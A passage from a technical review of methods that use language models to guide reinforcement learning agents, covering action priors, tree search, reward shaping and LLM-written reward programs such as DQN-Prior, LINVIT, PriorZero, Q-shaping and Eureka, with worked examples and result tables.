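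Queries during training made MIRA slower than PPO for the same number of training steps. MIRA still reached a return of 0.5 on every task in the timing test. PPO did so only on FrozenLake, a small grid where PPO eventually caught up with MIRA. MIRA's users also have to tune the weights η and ξ.

### What a bad suggestion does

The mildest effect of a bad suggestion is wasted exploration. In Crafter, 16% of ELLM's suggestions made no sense, such as "mine grass", and another 14% didn't fit the situation. A further 5% were impossible in the game and never earned a reward. The senseless suggestions did more damage because they made up 32% of the rewarded goals. ELLM counted an action as done if the agent tried it in front of the right object. Du and colleagues did not measure how much this reduced learning. In Housekeep, ELLM did best in the two rooms where the language model recognized over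 85% of the correct places for objects. In the other two rooms, it recognized 50% and 67%. This is consistent with errors wasting exploration, but there were only four rooms, and they differed in other ways.

Nourzad and Joe-Wong tested this more directly in MIRA by changing only the language model that supplied the advice. Gemma 3's advice was to check the door after every pickup, and the agent wasted steps and performed poorly. With Claude Sonnet 4's advice, which favored cautious exploration, the agent improved early, stalled and later recovered.

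A missing suggestion can do more lasting harm than a senseless one. Codex never suggested making a wooden pickaxe, which the agent needs to mine stone, so ELLM never rewarded this step, however long pretraining lasted. Du and colleagues propose adding a novelty bonus to encourage the agent to try things the language model doesn't suggest.

Errors in recognizing success can also mislead the agent. When Du and colleagues replaced the program that described the agent's actions with a learned model, the agent often received the reward for chopping grass when it chopped a tree. It never received that reward when it did chop grass, because the learned descriptions mentioned collecting a sapling instead. ELLM unlocked fewer achievements with these descriptions but still performed fairly well.

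The LGRL experiments measured the pursuit of infeasible goals better than anything else. In the cupboard task, Luijkx and colleagues recorded the critic's value for each option throughout training. After about 50,000 steps, gripping from the side and placing the box vertically had the highest values, and the agent eventually stopped trying the top grip. Those steps were in simulation, where a collision does no damage.

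Another approach is to look for infeasible goals before the agent pursues them. *Subgoal Graph-Augmented Planning for LLM-Guided Open-World Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Teng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for Crafter in which one language model proposes plans, a second criticizes them and a third revises them. All three consult a graph of the dependencies between subgoals. A language model built this graph from the paper that introduced Crafter and part of the game's code, so the method needs documentation for the environment.

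Habits that persist after the guidance ends have been tested the least. In MIRA's closest test, Nourzad and Joe-Wong switched to a different language model late in training and stopped screening its answers. Learning slowed and the final return fell slightly. By then the advice had little weight, so the test provides little evidence about habits formed early. Du and colleagues observed the opposite problem when they continued training ELLM's pretrained policy on Crafter tasks instead of using it to guide a new agent. Rewards were suddenly much rarer, and the agent often unlearned useful behavior, including how to move around.

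In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations*, Kadkol and Wong (2026) address such habits. A language model writes a program that recommends actions, and the agent learns from the program's attempts before starting its own. If the agent learns Q-values for the recommended actions, it tends to copy the program's mistakes and has to unlearn them later. Kadkol and Wong instead have the agent learn only how promising each state is, and use that estimate as the starting value for every action in the state. The agent then begins with no preference for the program's actions. It still follows the program in some of its exploratory steps, but less often as training proceeds.

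They replaced one or two of the program's eight skills with random actions, then tested the agent on a task in which it unlocks a door and fetches a box. The agent still learned faster than one without advice. But random actions don't consistently lead to the same mistake, whereas a language model may recommend the same wrong action every time, and the agent is more likely to make that a habit.

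## Action priors in Q-learning and tree search

An action prior assigns a probability to each action in the current state, so it guides the agent more directly than a suggested goal or plan does. The agent combines these probabilities with what it has learned about rewards. The language model may give the best action a very low probability or leave it out, and whether the agent can still discover that action depends largely on how the method treats such actions.

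### Combining a prior with Q-values

Yan, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Model Priors*, derive a way of combining the two from Bayes' rule. They start from how probable each action would be if one already knew that the attempt would succeed. With p(a) for the language model's probability of action a in the current state, Bayes' rule gives

p(a | success) ∝ p(success | a) × p(a),

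where ∝ means "is proportional to". The agent doesn't know how likely success is after each action, so Yan and colleagues assume that this likelihood is proportional to exp(Q(a)/α). Here Q(a) is the learned Q-value and α is a positive number that the designer chooses. The resulting policy is

π(a) ∝ p(a) exp(Q(a)/α).

The same policy results if the agent instead maximizes its average Q-value minus a KL penalty with weight α:

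Σ π(a)Q(a) − α Σ π(a) ln[π(a)/p(a)].

*Large Language Models Explore by Latent Distilling* (2026) solves a problem of this form with a Lagrange multiplier c, which keeps the sum of the probabilities at 1. Setting the derivative with respect to π(a) to zero gives

Q(a) − α[ln π(a) + 1] + α ln p(a) − c = 0,

and therefore

ln π(a) = ln p(a) + Q(a)/α + constant.

Taking exponentials of both sides gives the Bayesian policy again.

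The table applies this policy to the earlier cup example, with Q-values that favor the dishwasher.

| Where to look | Prior | Q-value | Policy at α = 1 | Policy at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cupboard | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.751 | 0.051 |
| Dishwasher | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.155 | 0.943 |
| Drawer | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.094 | 0.006 |

The agent prefers the dishwasher once the dishwasher's Q-value exceeds the cupboard's by more than α ln(0.8/0.1), or about 2.1α. At α = 0.1, the required lead is about 0.21. At α = 1, it is about 2.1, which is impossible when the largest reward is 1, so the agent would keep preferring the cupboard no matter how much experience it had.

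The required lead grows slowly as the prior probability falls, because it depends on a logarithm. If the prior gave the dishwasher 0.001 and the cupboard 0.899, a lead of 0.68 would be enough at α = 0.1. But if the prior gives an action exactly zero, the policy also gives it zero, whatever its Q-value. *SkillShift-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use websites, uses the same kind of penalty but avoids this case by assuming that the prior and the policy share a fixed set of actions, over which it calculates the divergence. This assumption may not hold when a language model proposes only a handful of actions.

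### DQN-Prior: choosing from a few proposals

Yan and colleagues turned the formula into a learning method called DQN-Prior. It builds on DQN, a form of Q-learning in which a neural network estimates the Q-values. At each step, the method does the following:

1. The language model reads a description of the state and the permitted actions, and produces k outputs, usually five. A simple rule converts each output into a permitted action.
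2. The agent chooses among these k proposals with probabilities proportional to exp(Q(a)/α). A proposal that comes up twice counts twice, which is how the prior affects the choice.
3. The agent takes the action and stores the result.
4. The method updates the Q-values towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum runs only over the proposals for the next state s′. Ordinary DQN takes it over every permitted action.

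As k grows without limit, the choice in step 2 approaches the policy derived above. The language model stays fixed, and the agent trains only a small network that estimates Q-values from the text of states and actions.

One test used ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, such as putting a cellphone on an armchair. The agent chooses from up to 50 actions and receives a reward only when it completes the task. Ordinary DQN struggled to get started, while DQN-Prior learned to complete many of the tasks. It also learned faster than DQN in two smaller environments, with four and eight actions, where the language model could not solve the task alone.

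After training with five proposals from Qwen-1.5 7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, Yan and colleagues varied the number of proposals:

| Proposals per step | Success on training tasks | Success on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| 15 | 0.65 | 0.42 |

With a single proposal there is nothing for the Q-values to rank, so the first row shows the language model acting alone. More proposals are more likely to include a good action, but Yan and colleagues suggest that too many bring in actions the Q-network rarely saw in training, whose values it may estimate poorly. The difference between 0.38 and 0.42 is one task, because there were only about two dozen unseen tasks. The learned Q-values also worked with proposals from other language models. A smaller Qwen model completed none of the training tasks alone, but completed 35%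 of them when these Q-values were used to choose among five proposals.

How the researchers read the prior also mattered. Qwen-1.5 7B completed 19% of the training tasks when it produced an output and the rule converted that output into an action. It completed none when the researchers instead calculated a probability for each permitted action from its tokens. This result may not tell us much about token probabilities in general, because the published formula exponentiates the probabilities themselves instead of their logarithms. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the formula can't make any action more than 2.7 times as likely as another. If the experiment followed the formula as printed, the prior was close to a random choice among up to 50 actions.

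### Learning from a fixed record

Yan and colleagues also tested priors in offline learning, where the agent learns from a record of earlier attempts and cannot make new ones. Errors in Q-values are harder to fix because the agent cannot try an overrated action and find out that it fails. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) deals with this by lowering the Q-values of actions in general while raising those of actions in the record. CQL-Prior does the same but considers only actions the language model proposes.

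In a text version of the cooking game Overcooked, the agent had to chop a tomato and a lettuce and deliver a salad. It earned 0.2 for each ingredient it chopped correctly and 1 for delivering the right dish, with small deductions for each step and for wrong deliveries. A larger model, Qwen-1.5 14B, generated the proposals. The table shows average scores, including the CQL-Prior result at 24,000 examples, which Yan and colleagues added in the 2025 conference version.

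| Examples in the record | CQL | CQL-Prior | Imitation of the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 | 0.32 | 1.01 | 0.57 |
| About 4,000 | 0.32 | 1.19 | 0.91 |
| About 8,000 | 0.32 | – | 0.78 |
| About 12,000 | 0.32 | – | 0.53 |
| About 24,000 | 1.33 | 1.31 | 0.74 |

A score of 0.32 means that the agent chopped the ingredients but never delivered the salad. CQL got no further with 12,000 examples, whereas CQL-Prior often delivered the salad after learning from about 1,000. Yan and colleagues therefore estimate that the prior cut the number of examples needed by at least 90%.

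In that comparison, one method often succeeded and the other never did, so their scores were not equal. If each attempt scored either 0.32 or 1.33, an average of 1.01 would mean that about two in three succeeded. With 24,000 examples, the two methods scored almost the same. The prior therefore made up for a lack of experience but added little when experience was plentiful. The gap was wider in ALFWorld, where CQL-Prior scored 0.80 and CQL scored 0.03 with 6,572 examples, all of them good.

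A third method, GFlan-Prior, uses the penalty form of the rule. Its policy is a small language model, Flan-T5, which is trained with PPO and penalized for departing from five proposals by the larger model. On the ALFWorld tasks it did much better than the same method without the penalty and about as well as DQN-Prior, though it was more sensitive to the choice of α. As defined, the penalty is infinite for any action missing from the five proposals, so a working program has to replace the zero probabilities of those actions with small positive numbers. The smaller these numbers are, the more strongly the agent avoids those actions.

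### When the right action is missing

Suppose the language model gives the right action a probability of 0.02. The chance that five independent draws include that action is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%. With ten draws, the chance is about 18%. The agent would need 114 draws for a 90% chance of seeing the action, and would never see it if its probability were zero.

Drawing a few proposals therefore restricts the agent much more than the formula it approximates. Suppose the right action has a Q-value of 0.6, every other action has a Q-value of 0, and α is 0.1. The formula would choose the right action 89% of the time, because its high Q-value outweighs its low prior. With five proposals, the right action is usually not among them, so the agent chooses it less than 10% of the time.

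The restriction also distorts the values of earlier steps. In the five-step cup task, opening the dishwasher has a Q-value of 0.73 when the robot is standing at it, so walking there should be worth 0.9 × 0.73, or 0.66. If the proposals omit "open the dishwasher" and the proposed actions are all worthless, the update moves the value of walking there towards zero. The robot would therefore learn little from finding the cup once by luck.

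Some of the five outputs may also repeat the same idea. In one published example, the task was to put a cellphone on an armchair, and the robot could go to a piece of furniture, check what it was carrying or look around. Two of the five outputs were about opening a drawer, two were about looking around, and one was about taking a CD from a side table. Opening and taking weren't permitted at that point, so the conversion rule had to replace those three outputs.

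Larger models generally supplied better proposals. With five proposals per step, Qwen-1.5 32B completed 77% of the training tasks, compared with 62% for the 7B model. Larger models omit needed actions less often, but the agent still cannot add an action of its own. A designer could address this by adding a random permitted action to every list, though this would waste some attempts.

### LINVIT: a penalty on every action

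LINVIT (Language-Integrated Value Iteration) keeps every action available but penalizes departures from the prior. *How Can LLM Guide RL?* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) presents it for environments with a limited number of states and actions. The agent estimates how the environment works by counting what has followed each action, and calculates an optimistic and a pessimistic Q-value. It mostly follows the policy that maximizes the optimistic value minus λ times the divergence from the prior. On average once per attempt, it instead takes the action with the widest gap between the two Q-values.

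The theory gives a limit on how far the final policy π̂ can fall short of the optimal policy π*:

V(π*) − V(π̂) ≤ shortfall on the penalized objective + λ KL(π*‖p).

More data reduces the first term. The second term comes from using the prior, and it depends on how far the optimal policy is from the language model's suggestions. If the optimal policy always takes one particular action in each state, every step adds −ln p(a) to the divergence, where p(a) is the probability the prior gives that action. For a five-step task in which the prior gives each right action a probability of 0.5, the divergence is 3.5. If the prior gives one of those actions only 0.02, the divergence rises to 6.7. At λ = 0.01, this raises the second term from 0.035 to 0.067.

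Zhang and colleagues claim that LINVIT can find the optimal policy even if the prior is poor. To get within ε of it, they set λ to ε divided by twice the divergence, which keeps the loss from staying close to the prior at or below ε/2. The agent then needs enough data to reduce the remaining error to ε/2 as well. The theorem as printed omits the divergence from the required number of attempts, but the inequality in its proof makes that number proportional to the divergence. Lowering the prior probability of the optimal action at one step from 0.5 to 0.02 therefore roughly doubles the number of attempts. Lowering it from 0.5 to one in a million multiplies the number by about five, whereas a method that samples proposals from the prior would need a million draws, on average, to produce the action.

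This is an advantage over a shortlist, but the guarantee no longer applies if the prior gives a necessary action zero probability, because the divergence is then infinite. The agent may still try the action and learn that it is valuable, since its exploratory steps ignore the prior. But the policy that LINVIT returns multiplies the prior by exp(Q/λ), so the action's probability remains zero.

The penalty weight λ also has to be small enough, and the right value depends on the optimal policy, which nobody knows in advance. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, for language models learning to answer correctly, a fixed penalty prevents even the best attainable policy from always being right. The size of the gap varies widely with λ. For example, suppose an agent makes a single choice between a right action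 with a reward of 1 and a wrong one with a reward of 0, and the prior gives the right action a probability of 0.02. The best penalized policy chooses correctly 99.8% of the time at λ = 0.1, 75% at λ = 0.2 and only 13% at λ = 0.5. A poor prior therefore permits near-optimal behavior if it gives every action some probability and the weight is low, but the weight has to fall to zero for the agent to reach the optimum.

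The guarantee can't be used to predict how much data an agent needs. The required number of attempts grows with the sixth power of H and the fourth power of the number of actions. For a kitchen with ten states, ten actions, five-step attempts and a margin of 0.1, these factors alone give more than 10¹¹ attempts, even though choosing actions at random finds the cup about once in 10⁵ attempts.

### SLINVIT and its human reviewer

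For their experiments, Zhang and colleagues used a simplified version called SLINVIT. It doesn't learn Q-values. It searches a few steps ahead, following the k actions that the language model suggests at each step, and scores every resulting sequence as

estimated value of the final state + λ × sum of the language model's probabilities for the actions.

With three suggestions per step and two steps of lookahead, SLINVIT compares nine sequences, executes the best one, and starts again. In one example, the task is to clean a cloth, but the language model favors taking a towel. The search still finds the sequence with the cloth because it also follows the other suggestions.

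The score uses probabilities instead of their logarithms, so a very unlikely action loses at most λ compared with a certain one. This penalty is gentler than LINVIT's. However, only the k suggested actions get a score, so the method excludes all others, as DQN-Prior does.

For household tasks, the language model writes a program that estimates the value of a state. The program lists the conditions for success and returns the fraction that the current state satisfies. For putting a cup on a table, the conditions would be that the robot has picked up the cup and the cup is on the table. A person reviews this code once, before the tests begin. One review is enough because only the objects and places change between tasks, not the conditions. The review is worthwhile because a missing condition would distort the score in every task of that type. But the reviewer doesn't see the plans themselves,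 and would not notice if the language model kept leaving out a useful action.

SLINVIT succeeded on 97.0% of 134 ALFWorld tasks, six more tasks than Reflexion, which succeeded on 92.5%. In Reflexion, the same language model comments on its failed attempts and tries again. Unlike SLINVIT, Reflexion had no reviewed scoring program, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the prior.

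When the conditions for success are hard to write down, SLINVIT estimates a state's value by letting the language model act until the end of the attempt and recording the reward. With this method, it succeeded in 70.6% of database query-writing tasks, compared with 58.7% for ReAct, which alternates written reasoning with actions. Using two trials per estimate raised its success rate to 73.9%. Both versions of SLINVIT have to try several actions from the same state, which is easy in a text environment but rarely possible for a robot once it has moved an object.

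### PriorZero: a prior at the root of the search

PriorZero, which Xiong and colleagues presented in May 2026, also looks ahead before acting, but does so in its imagination. It learns a world model, a neural network that predicts the next state and reward after an action. The agent uses these predictions for Monte Carlo tree search. The current state is the root of a tree, and each imagined action leads to a new node. In the standard form of this search, the agent explores the action with the highest value of

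Q(a) + c P(a) √N / (1 + n(a)),

where P(a) is the prior, N is the number of visits to the node, n(a) is the number of times the search has tried the action there, and c is a constant. A high prior attracts early visits. As an action accumulates visits, the second term shrinks and its estimated value counts for more. After 25 simulated sequences, PriorZero acts, favoring the actions that the search has visited most.

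The world model has its own policy, which serves as the prior throughout the tree. PriorZero mixes in the language model's prior only at the root:

P(a) = (1 − α) × world model's probability + α × language model's probability,

with α = 0.5. In this formula α is the language model's share of the mixture, not a penalty weight. The root corresponds to a real situation that the program can describe in words. Deeper nodes are predictions in the form of lists of numbers, and the language model would have nothing to read there. The restriction also saves computation, since PriorZero consults the language model once per real step.

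In one game, the agent kept walking north into a closet and back again. The world model still assigned north a probability of 0.59 and west 0.24, while the language model assigned west 0.95 and north 0.02. Mixing the two gave west about 0.60 and north 0.31, which directed the search towards the way out.

Adding the two probabilities also protects the agent better than multiplying by the prior does when the language model wrongly gives an action zero probability. If the language model had given north zero, north would still have had a probability of 0.30 at the root. A mistaken zero can at most halve an action's prior, and the search can then raise the action's share of visits if its value turns out to be high.

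The language model writes an analysis of the situation before it rates the actions. Its instructions require this analysis to be neutral and not to settle on an action, because Xiong and colleagues wanted to prevent the model from choosing first and then justifying its choice.

Unlike DQN-Prior, PriorZero also trains the language model. In the text games, it alternates between 2,000 updates to the world model and 200 to the language model. It trains the language model with PPO, calculating each action's advantage from the rewards that followed and the world model's values. The prior can therefore improve with experience, but errors in the world model's values can also make it worse.

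#### Results and ablations

Xiong and colleagues compared PriorZero with UniZero, which has the same kind of world model and search but no language model. They tested both on four text adventure games from the Jericho collection, using three random seeds. PriorZero reached high scores much earlier in Acorn Court and OmniQuest and had a higher final score in Zork I, which has up to 55 actions per step and episodes of up to 500 steps. In Detective, the easiest of the four, UniZero led early, but PriorZero kept improving and eventually overtook it.

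PriorZero and UniZero were also trained on 18 levels of BabyAI, the world of rooms and doors in which SayCanPay's agent had to move a ball. The average return was 0.82 for PriorZero and 0.79 for UniZero. The largest difference was on a level with instructions such as fetching an object next to another one, where PriorZero scored 0.96 and UniZero 0. That level alone should put PriorZero ahead by 0.05 in the average, but the reported gap is only 0.03, even though UniZero was ahead on just one of the other levels, and only slightly. The discrepancy may be because the level scores come from two seeds and the average from three. The evidence for a large benefit on certain instructions is stronger than the evidence for a general improvement.

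Removing parts of PriorZero in Detective and Zork I had these effects:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Language model never trained | Early help, then a plateau, with poor results even in Detective |
| Language model trained from the start, without alternation | Mediocre in Detective, collapse in Zork I |
| No written analysis | Training failed with numerical errors |
| Full training weight on the analysis as well as the action | Unstable learning and lower final scores |
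| No tree search | Collapse in both games |
| 7B language model instead of 3B | Better in Zork I, more variable in Detective |

Xiong and colleagues ran the failed variants with only one seed, so the table shows which changes break the system more reliably than it shows the size of each effect. The result for the untrained language model seems to conflict with DQN-Prior, whose language model also stays fixed. A likely reason is that DQN-Prior uses Q-values to choose among the proposals, while PriorZero still takes half of the root prior from the language model even after the world model has learned more about the game.

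The search also contributed a great deal. On several BabyAI levels that require a sequence of subgoals, the trained language model scored close to zero on its own, while the full system scored at least 0.90. Neither PriorZero nor UniZero made progress on a level where the agent has to work out that it must unlock a door.

PriorZero reduces the experience an agent needs, but not the computation. A run of 50,000 steps in a Jericho game took about 35 hours on four H200 processors, which are among the more powerful chips for training AI.

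### LaGO: guidance without text

All the methods so far need states and actions that can be put into words. A robot arm's position is a list of numbers, and it is awkward to ask a language model to rate an action like "move the gripper 3 millimeters left". LaGO (Latent Action Guidance for Online Reinforcement Learning) instead passes information about states and actions through the model's internal representations.

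In the first stage of *LaGO* (Liu, Huang and Wu, 2026), small networks learn to convert states and actions into the kind of vectors that the language model, Llama 2 7B, processes internally. The model receives these vectors with a text description of the task, and a new output layer learns from expert demonstrations to predict the next action. In the second stage, the resulting action predictor serves as a fixed prior while a much smaller policy learns through PPO, with an added penalty for diverging from the prior.

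LaGO penalizes the agent for giving a low probability to actions that the prior favors, whereas LINVIT penalizes it for taking actions that are unlikely under the prior. With a fixed set of actions, LaGO's penalty is −β ln π(a), where a is the prior's favored action. The agent can therefore still take actions that have zero probability under the prior, but the penalty keeps pushing it toward the favored action even when that action is wrong. Suppose the favored action earns 0 and another action earns 1. The agent maximizes (1 − x) + β ln x, where x is its probability of taking the favored action, and the best choice is x = β. At β = 0.1, it would keep taking the wrong action 10% of the time. Liu and colleagues apply the penalty throughout training and suggest reducing it gradually in future work.

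LaGO was tested on CLEVR-Robot, where an agent arranges five balls by choosing from 40 possible movements, and on Meta-World, where a robot arm handles doors, drawers and other objects with continuous movements.

| Average success rate | PPO | LaGO |
|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-Robot, all tasks | 15.1% | 27.2% |
| CLEVR-Robot, hardest unseen tasks | 0.7% | 14.0% |
| Meta-World, all tasks | 2.7% | 15.2% |
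| Meta-World, hardest unseen tasks | 0.5% | 5.8% |

PPO learned without the expert demonstrations, so LaGO's gains over it don't show how much the language model's own knowledge contributed. A comparison on Meta-World gives some indication. When Liu and colleagues kept the same demonstrations but replaced Llama 2 7B with the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama, LaGO's results dropped clearly and were sometimes worse than PPO's.

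Liu and colleagues intended LaGO for language models that are too inaccurate to control a robot directly. In the Meta-World comparison, however, the prior controlling the robot directly outperformed both PPO and LaGO policies trained for 20 million steps. LaGO's practical advantage there is its small final policy, which has about 57,000 parameters and can run without the seven-billion-parameter model that guided its training.

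## Value estimates and reward programs written by a language model

If a language model's estimate of what is valuable is wrong, using it in the reward can change which behavior is best. The error is easier to correct when the estimate only sets the agent's starting values, because the agent still learns from the environment's own rewards, though experience does not correct it in every case.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

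Reward shaping means adding rewards for intermediate progress. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of extra reward that never changes which policies are best. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which can be a rough guess at the state's value. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives an extra

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

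Suppose a robot can reach both the cupboard and the table from where it stands, so fetching the cup takes three actions. A language model has written a program that returns a potential of 0.1 when the cupboard is closed, 0.2 when it is open and 0.5 when the gripper holds the cup. The potential is 0 once the attempt is over. With γ = 0.9, the robot receives these extra rewards:

| Action | Extra reward | Discounted to the start |
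|---|---|---|
| Open the cupboard | 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.08 | 0.080 |
| Take the cup | 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.25 | 0.225 |
| Put the cup on the table | 0.9 × 0 − 0.5 = −0.50 | −0.405 |
| Total | | −0.100 |

The total is minus the potential of the first state. Writing out the sum shows why:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

Each potential in the middle appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. Φ(s₃) is zero, so only −Φ(s₀) remains, and the robot's choices can't affect it. A robot that opens and closes the cupboard forever gets 0.08 for each opening and −0.11 for each closing, and its discounted total is also −0.1. Every policy loses the same amount, so the best policy stays the best however poor the language model's potentials are, though poor potentials can still slow learning.

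For an attempt of T steps, *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives the extra return as γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If an attempt can end in a state whose potential isn't zero, the first term depends on where and when the attempt ends, and the guarantee can fail. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of reward for moving between states may make a worse policy look best, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

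In this special case, guidance has the same effect whether it is put in the reward or in the value function. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that an agent whose Q-values start at the potentials makes the same updates as an agent that receives the shaping rewards. Kadkol and Wong's method gives every action in a state the same starting value, so it is equivalent to potential-based shaping.

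A potential rates states, but a language model's advice is often about actions. If the potential also depends on the action, each action's learned Q-value falls by that action's potential, which can change their ranking. Suppose the dishwasher is truly worth 0.6 and the cupboard 0.5, and the advice gives them potentials of 0.4 and 0.1. The agent learns values of 0.2 and 0.4, so it goes to the cupboard. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) explains that the agent has to add the potentials back when it chooses an action. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes another remedy, which is to fade out the extra reward by the end of training.

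### A bonus that makes circling pay

Suppose the designer gives the robot a reward of 0.3 every time it takes the cup. The cupboard is open, and the robot can deliver the cup or put it back and take it again.

- Taking the cup and delivering it earns 0.3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2.
- Taking it and putting it back forever earns 0.3 + 0.81 × 0.3 + 0.81² × 0.3 + … = 0.3 / 0.19, or about 1.58.

The best policy is never to deliver the cup, as it is for any bonus above about 0.21. With the potentials above, putting the cup back would reduce the robot's reward by 0.32, so the robot would gain nothing by repeating the action.

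*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes a well-known case. Its simulated cyclist received a reward for progress towards a goal but no penalty for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles. Ng and colleagues traced such failures to rewards that aren't derived from a potential function.

### LLM-guided Q-learning and Q-shaping

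Wu (2024), in *Enhancing Q-Learning with Large Language Model Heuristics*, puts the advice in the value function instead. The method, LLM-guided Q-learning, adds a heuristic term h to the Q-value:

q̂(s, a) = q(s, a) + h(s, a).

GPT-4 reads a description of the task and writes a short program that returns a few examples, each with a state, an action and a Q-value. Good actions get high values and bad ones get zero or less. The agent's Q-network trains on these examples first and then learns from experience as usual. In another version, a person can give advice during training, such as "do not be lazy", and the language model turns it into more examples.

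Wu added this step to TD3, an algorithm for continuous movements in which one network estimates Q-values and another learns to choose actions with high estimates. Wu tested the combination on eight simulated control tasks, with two to four examples per task. The table shows how many steps, in thousands, each method needed to reach 80% of peak performance, averaged over ten runs.

| Task | TD3 | TD3 with advice | Best of three other methods |
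|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | Failed | 140 | Failed |
| Inverted pendulum | 30 | 25 | 28 |
| Pendulum | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Hopper | 474 | 269 | 634 |
| Walker | 569 | 514 | 524 |
| Half cheetah | 844 | 689 | 716 |
| Ant | 444 | 389 | Over 1,000 |
| Humanoid | 664 | 594 | 444 |

Advice helped TD3 on every task, but mostly by 10% to 20%. On the pendulum, the gain equals the interval between evaluations. The clearest benefit was on the mountain car task, where a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. No method succeeded on it without advice. On the humanoid, the most complex task, the SAC algorithm learned faster without any advice. Wu notes that the quality of the language model's values falls as tasks get harder.

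The successor, Q-shaping, also trains the policy directly towards the good actions and away from the bad ones. In *From Reward Shaping to Q-Shaping*, Wu (2024) tested it on 20 tasks with GPT-4o. Q-shaping reached the 80% mark an average of 16.87% faster than the best baseline on each task, and 55.39% faster than TD3.

Part of that 16.87% gain comes from a third change, not from the advice. Q-shaping starts 20 agents, lets them explore, discards the ten weaker ones and averages the results of the rest. Each baseline had ten runs, and none were discarded. In a separate test on four robot-arm tasks, discarding the weaker agents cut the number of steps by between 4% and 41%. The advice still accounted for most of the improvement there, since plain TD3 failed on three of the four tasks and Q-shaping without the selection solved all of them.

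Wu also reports a 253.80% advantage over language-model-written rewards on the same four tasks. One of the two systems in that comparison was Eureka, which normally uses feedback to revise its rewards over several rounds. Wu limited it to one round because each takes so long, so the rewards were never revised.

### Does wrong advice wear off?

Both papers claim that wrong values do not affect the agent's final performance. The proof depends on several conditions.

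The advice has to stop before learning ends, because if h stayed in every update, it would act exactly like an extra reward and could change which policy is best. Wu assumes this in the proof and so leaves h out of the final equation.

The agent also has to keep trying the relevant actions. Wu's theorem compares the agent with the best policy for the environment as recorded in the agent's own experience. If the agent has never gone to the dishwasher, the best policy for that record doesn't include going there either, and the theorem still holds. The accompanying estimate of how much experience the agent needs assumes that the record already covers the actions of the policy in question, and it has no term for how wrong the advice was.

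Optimistic and pessimistic errors have different effects on an agent that always picks the action with the highest estimate, because the agent corrects an estimate only after trying the action. Suppose opening the cupboard is worth 0.1 and opening the dishwasher is worth 0.6. If the language model rates the cupboard at 1 and the dishwasher correctly, the agent opens the cupboard and, with a step size of 0.5, lowers its estimate to 0.55. It then opens the dishwasher. If the language model instead rates the dishwasher at 0 and the cupboard correctly, the agent opens the cupboard and its estimate stays at 0.1. That is still the highest estimate, so the agent never opens the dishwasher.

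Random exploration helps if the mistake is about a single step. An agent with ten actions that acts at random 10% of the time tries any particular action about once in 100 opportunities, and one success is enough to raise the dishwasher's estimate to 0.3. But if the language model underrates three steps in a row, such as walking to the dishwasher, opening it and taking the cup, the agent completes the sequence by chance only about once in a million attempts.

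TD3 explores by adding small random variations to its preferred movement. With the standard deviation of 0.1 in Wu's settings, it would try a movement at least 0.5 higher about once in 3.5 million steps. TD3 usually begins with a period of random movements, which makes it less likely to miss such movements. Wu acknowledges that underrating the best action does harm when another action looks better, because the agent then needs to make a good attempt by chance or receive better advice.

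Third, the proofs treat Q-values as entries in a table, where correcting one entry does not change the others. In a neural network, a low value for opening the dishwasher may also lower the value of opening a drawer, and experience with one action may or may not correct the value of the other. But two to four examples are few compared with the thousands of updates that follow, so those updates may quickly erase the effect of bad advice.

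Wu's experiment supports the claim for an easy case. It used deliberately wrong values in place of a language model's. These values favored letting a pendulum hang motionless when the task was to hold it upright. The agent recovered whether it received them at the start, halfway through, after it had learned the task, or every 10,000 steps. An agent given a misleading shaping reward did not recover. The case is easy because a pendulum has one joint and the task gives a reward at every step, so the agent soon reaches the positions that the wrong values rate poorly. The Q-shaping paper lists recovery from wrong advice among its hypotheses but doesn't test deliberately wrong values.

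### Eureka: writing, testing and revising rewards

Eureka takes the riskier route of letting a language model write the whole reward, and relies on testing to find the mistakes. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, describe a cycle with five steps:

1. GPT-4 reads a description of the task and the simulator's source code, without any existing reward, and writes 16 reward programs.
2. A separate agent trains on each program that runs.
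3. A success measure, F, scores the trained agents.
4. A script summarizes how F and each part of the best program's reward changed during training.
5. GPT-4 reads the best program and the summary, and writes 16 revisions.

Each run consists of five rounds, and the researchers made five runs per task, which produced up to 400 reward programs for each task. In one example, a robot hand has to turn an object. The first program rewarded the right orientation but also, by mistake, rewarded the fingertips for being farther from the object. The revisions rewarded closeness instead and added a penalty for spinning the object too fast.

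The summary matters because F alone shows how well an agent did but not which part of the reward hurt its performance. When Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4 only the F scores, average performance on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6%.

The Eureka paper reports that, across 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot, its rewards beat those written by human experts on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalized improvement of 52%. The 83% seems to include ties, because the more detailed results show Eureka equaling or beating the experts on 24 tasks, which is 83% of 29.

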